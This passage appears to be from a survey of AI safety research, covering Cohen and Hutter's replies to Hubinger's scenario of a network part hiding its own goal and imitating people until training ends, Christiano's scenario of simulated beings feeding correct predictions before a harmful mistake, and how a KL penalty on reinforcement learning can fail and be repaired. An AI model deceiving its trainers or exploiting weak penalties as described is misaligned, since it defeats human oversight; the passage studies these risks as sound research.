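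A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggests that part of a network might develop a goal of its own and realise that training will change it if it predicts badly, although the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. That part would then imitate people accurately until training ended. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, nothing the part does during training affects the world beyond the current calculation, so it has no reason to form beliefs about a later time when it could act freely. Second, if it only ever approves the output of another part that imitates people, it adds nothing to accuracy, so training would tend to replace it with something useful or with a constant "yes".

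The second reply depends on the network's design. If the same weights both imitate people and pursue the hidden goal, training can't simply remove the goal and leave the imitation. Cohen and Hutter think those weights would still gradually specialise in imitation, but they accept that their argument is not conclusive.

Christiano suggested another possibility in 2016. A predictor that considers every possible program might take seriously a program that simulates a world with intelligent beings. If these beings guessed that someone was using their world to make predictions, they could output the right data for a long time and then insert a harmful mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds worth influencing. A program that picked it out directly, without simulating any beings, should be shorter and so have more weight. As in the dispute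 over the number of questions, the answer depends on which of two very long programs is shorter, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

The opening argument also has a weakness. No human has ever had a realistic chance of taking total control, so we have little historical evidence of what people would do with one. An imitator far more capable than any person would be in a situation its training data don't cover. The argument is stronger if imitators gain such abilities slowly and if there are many of them to keep one another in check.

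It also covers only systems that only imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning with long-term goals much more dangerous, and developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better than imitation alone would. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty described in the previous section, which penalizes a model for moving too far from the imitator it started as. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can fail when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor that averages over its models. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

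Suppose the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand because it is unsure, while the demonstrator's real probability is one in a trillion. A policy that always takes the action incurs a penalty proportional to ln(1,000), or about 6.9, when it should be proportional to ln(1 trillion), or about 27.6. A large enough reward outweighs the smaller penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose basing the penalty on the imitator that asks for help. That imitator uses the lowest probability among the models it keeps, so if any of them gives the action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite.
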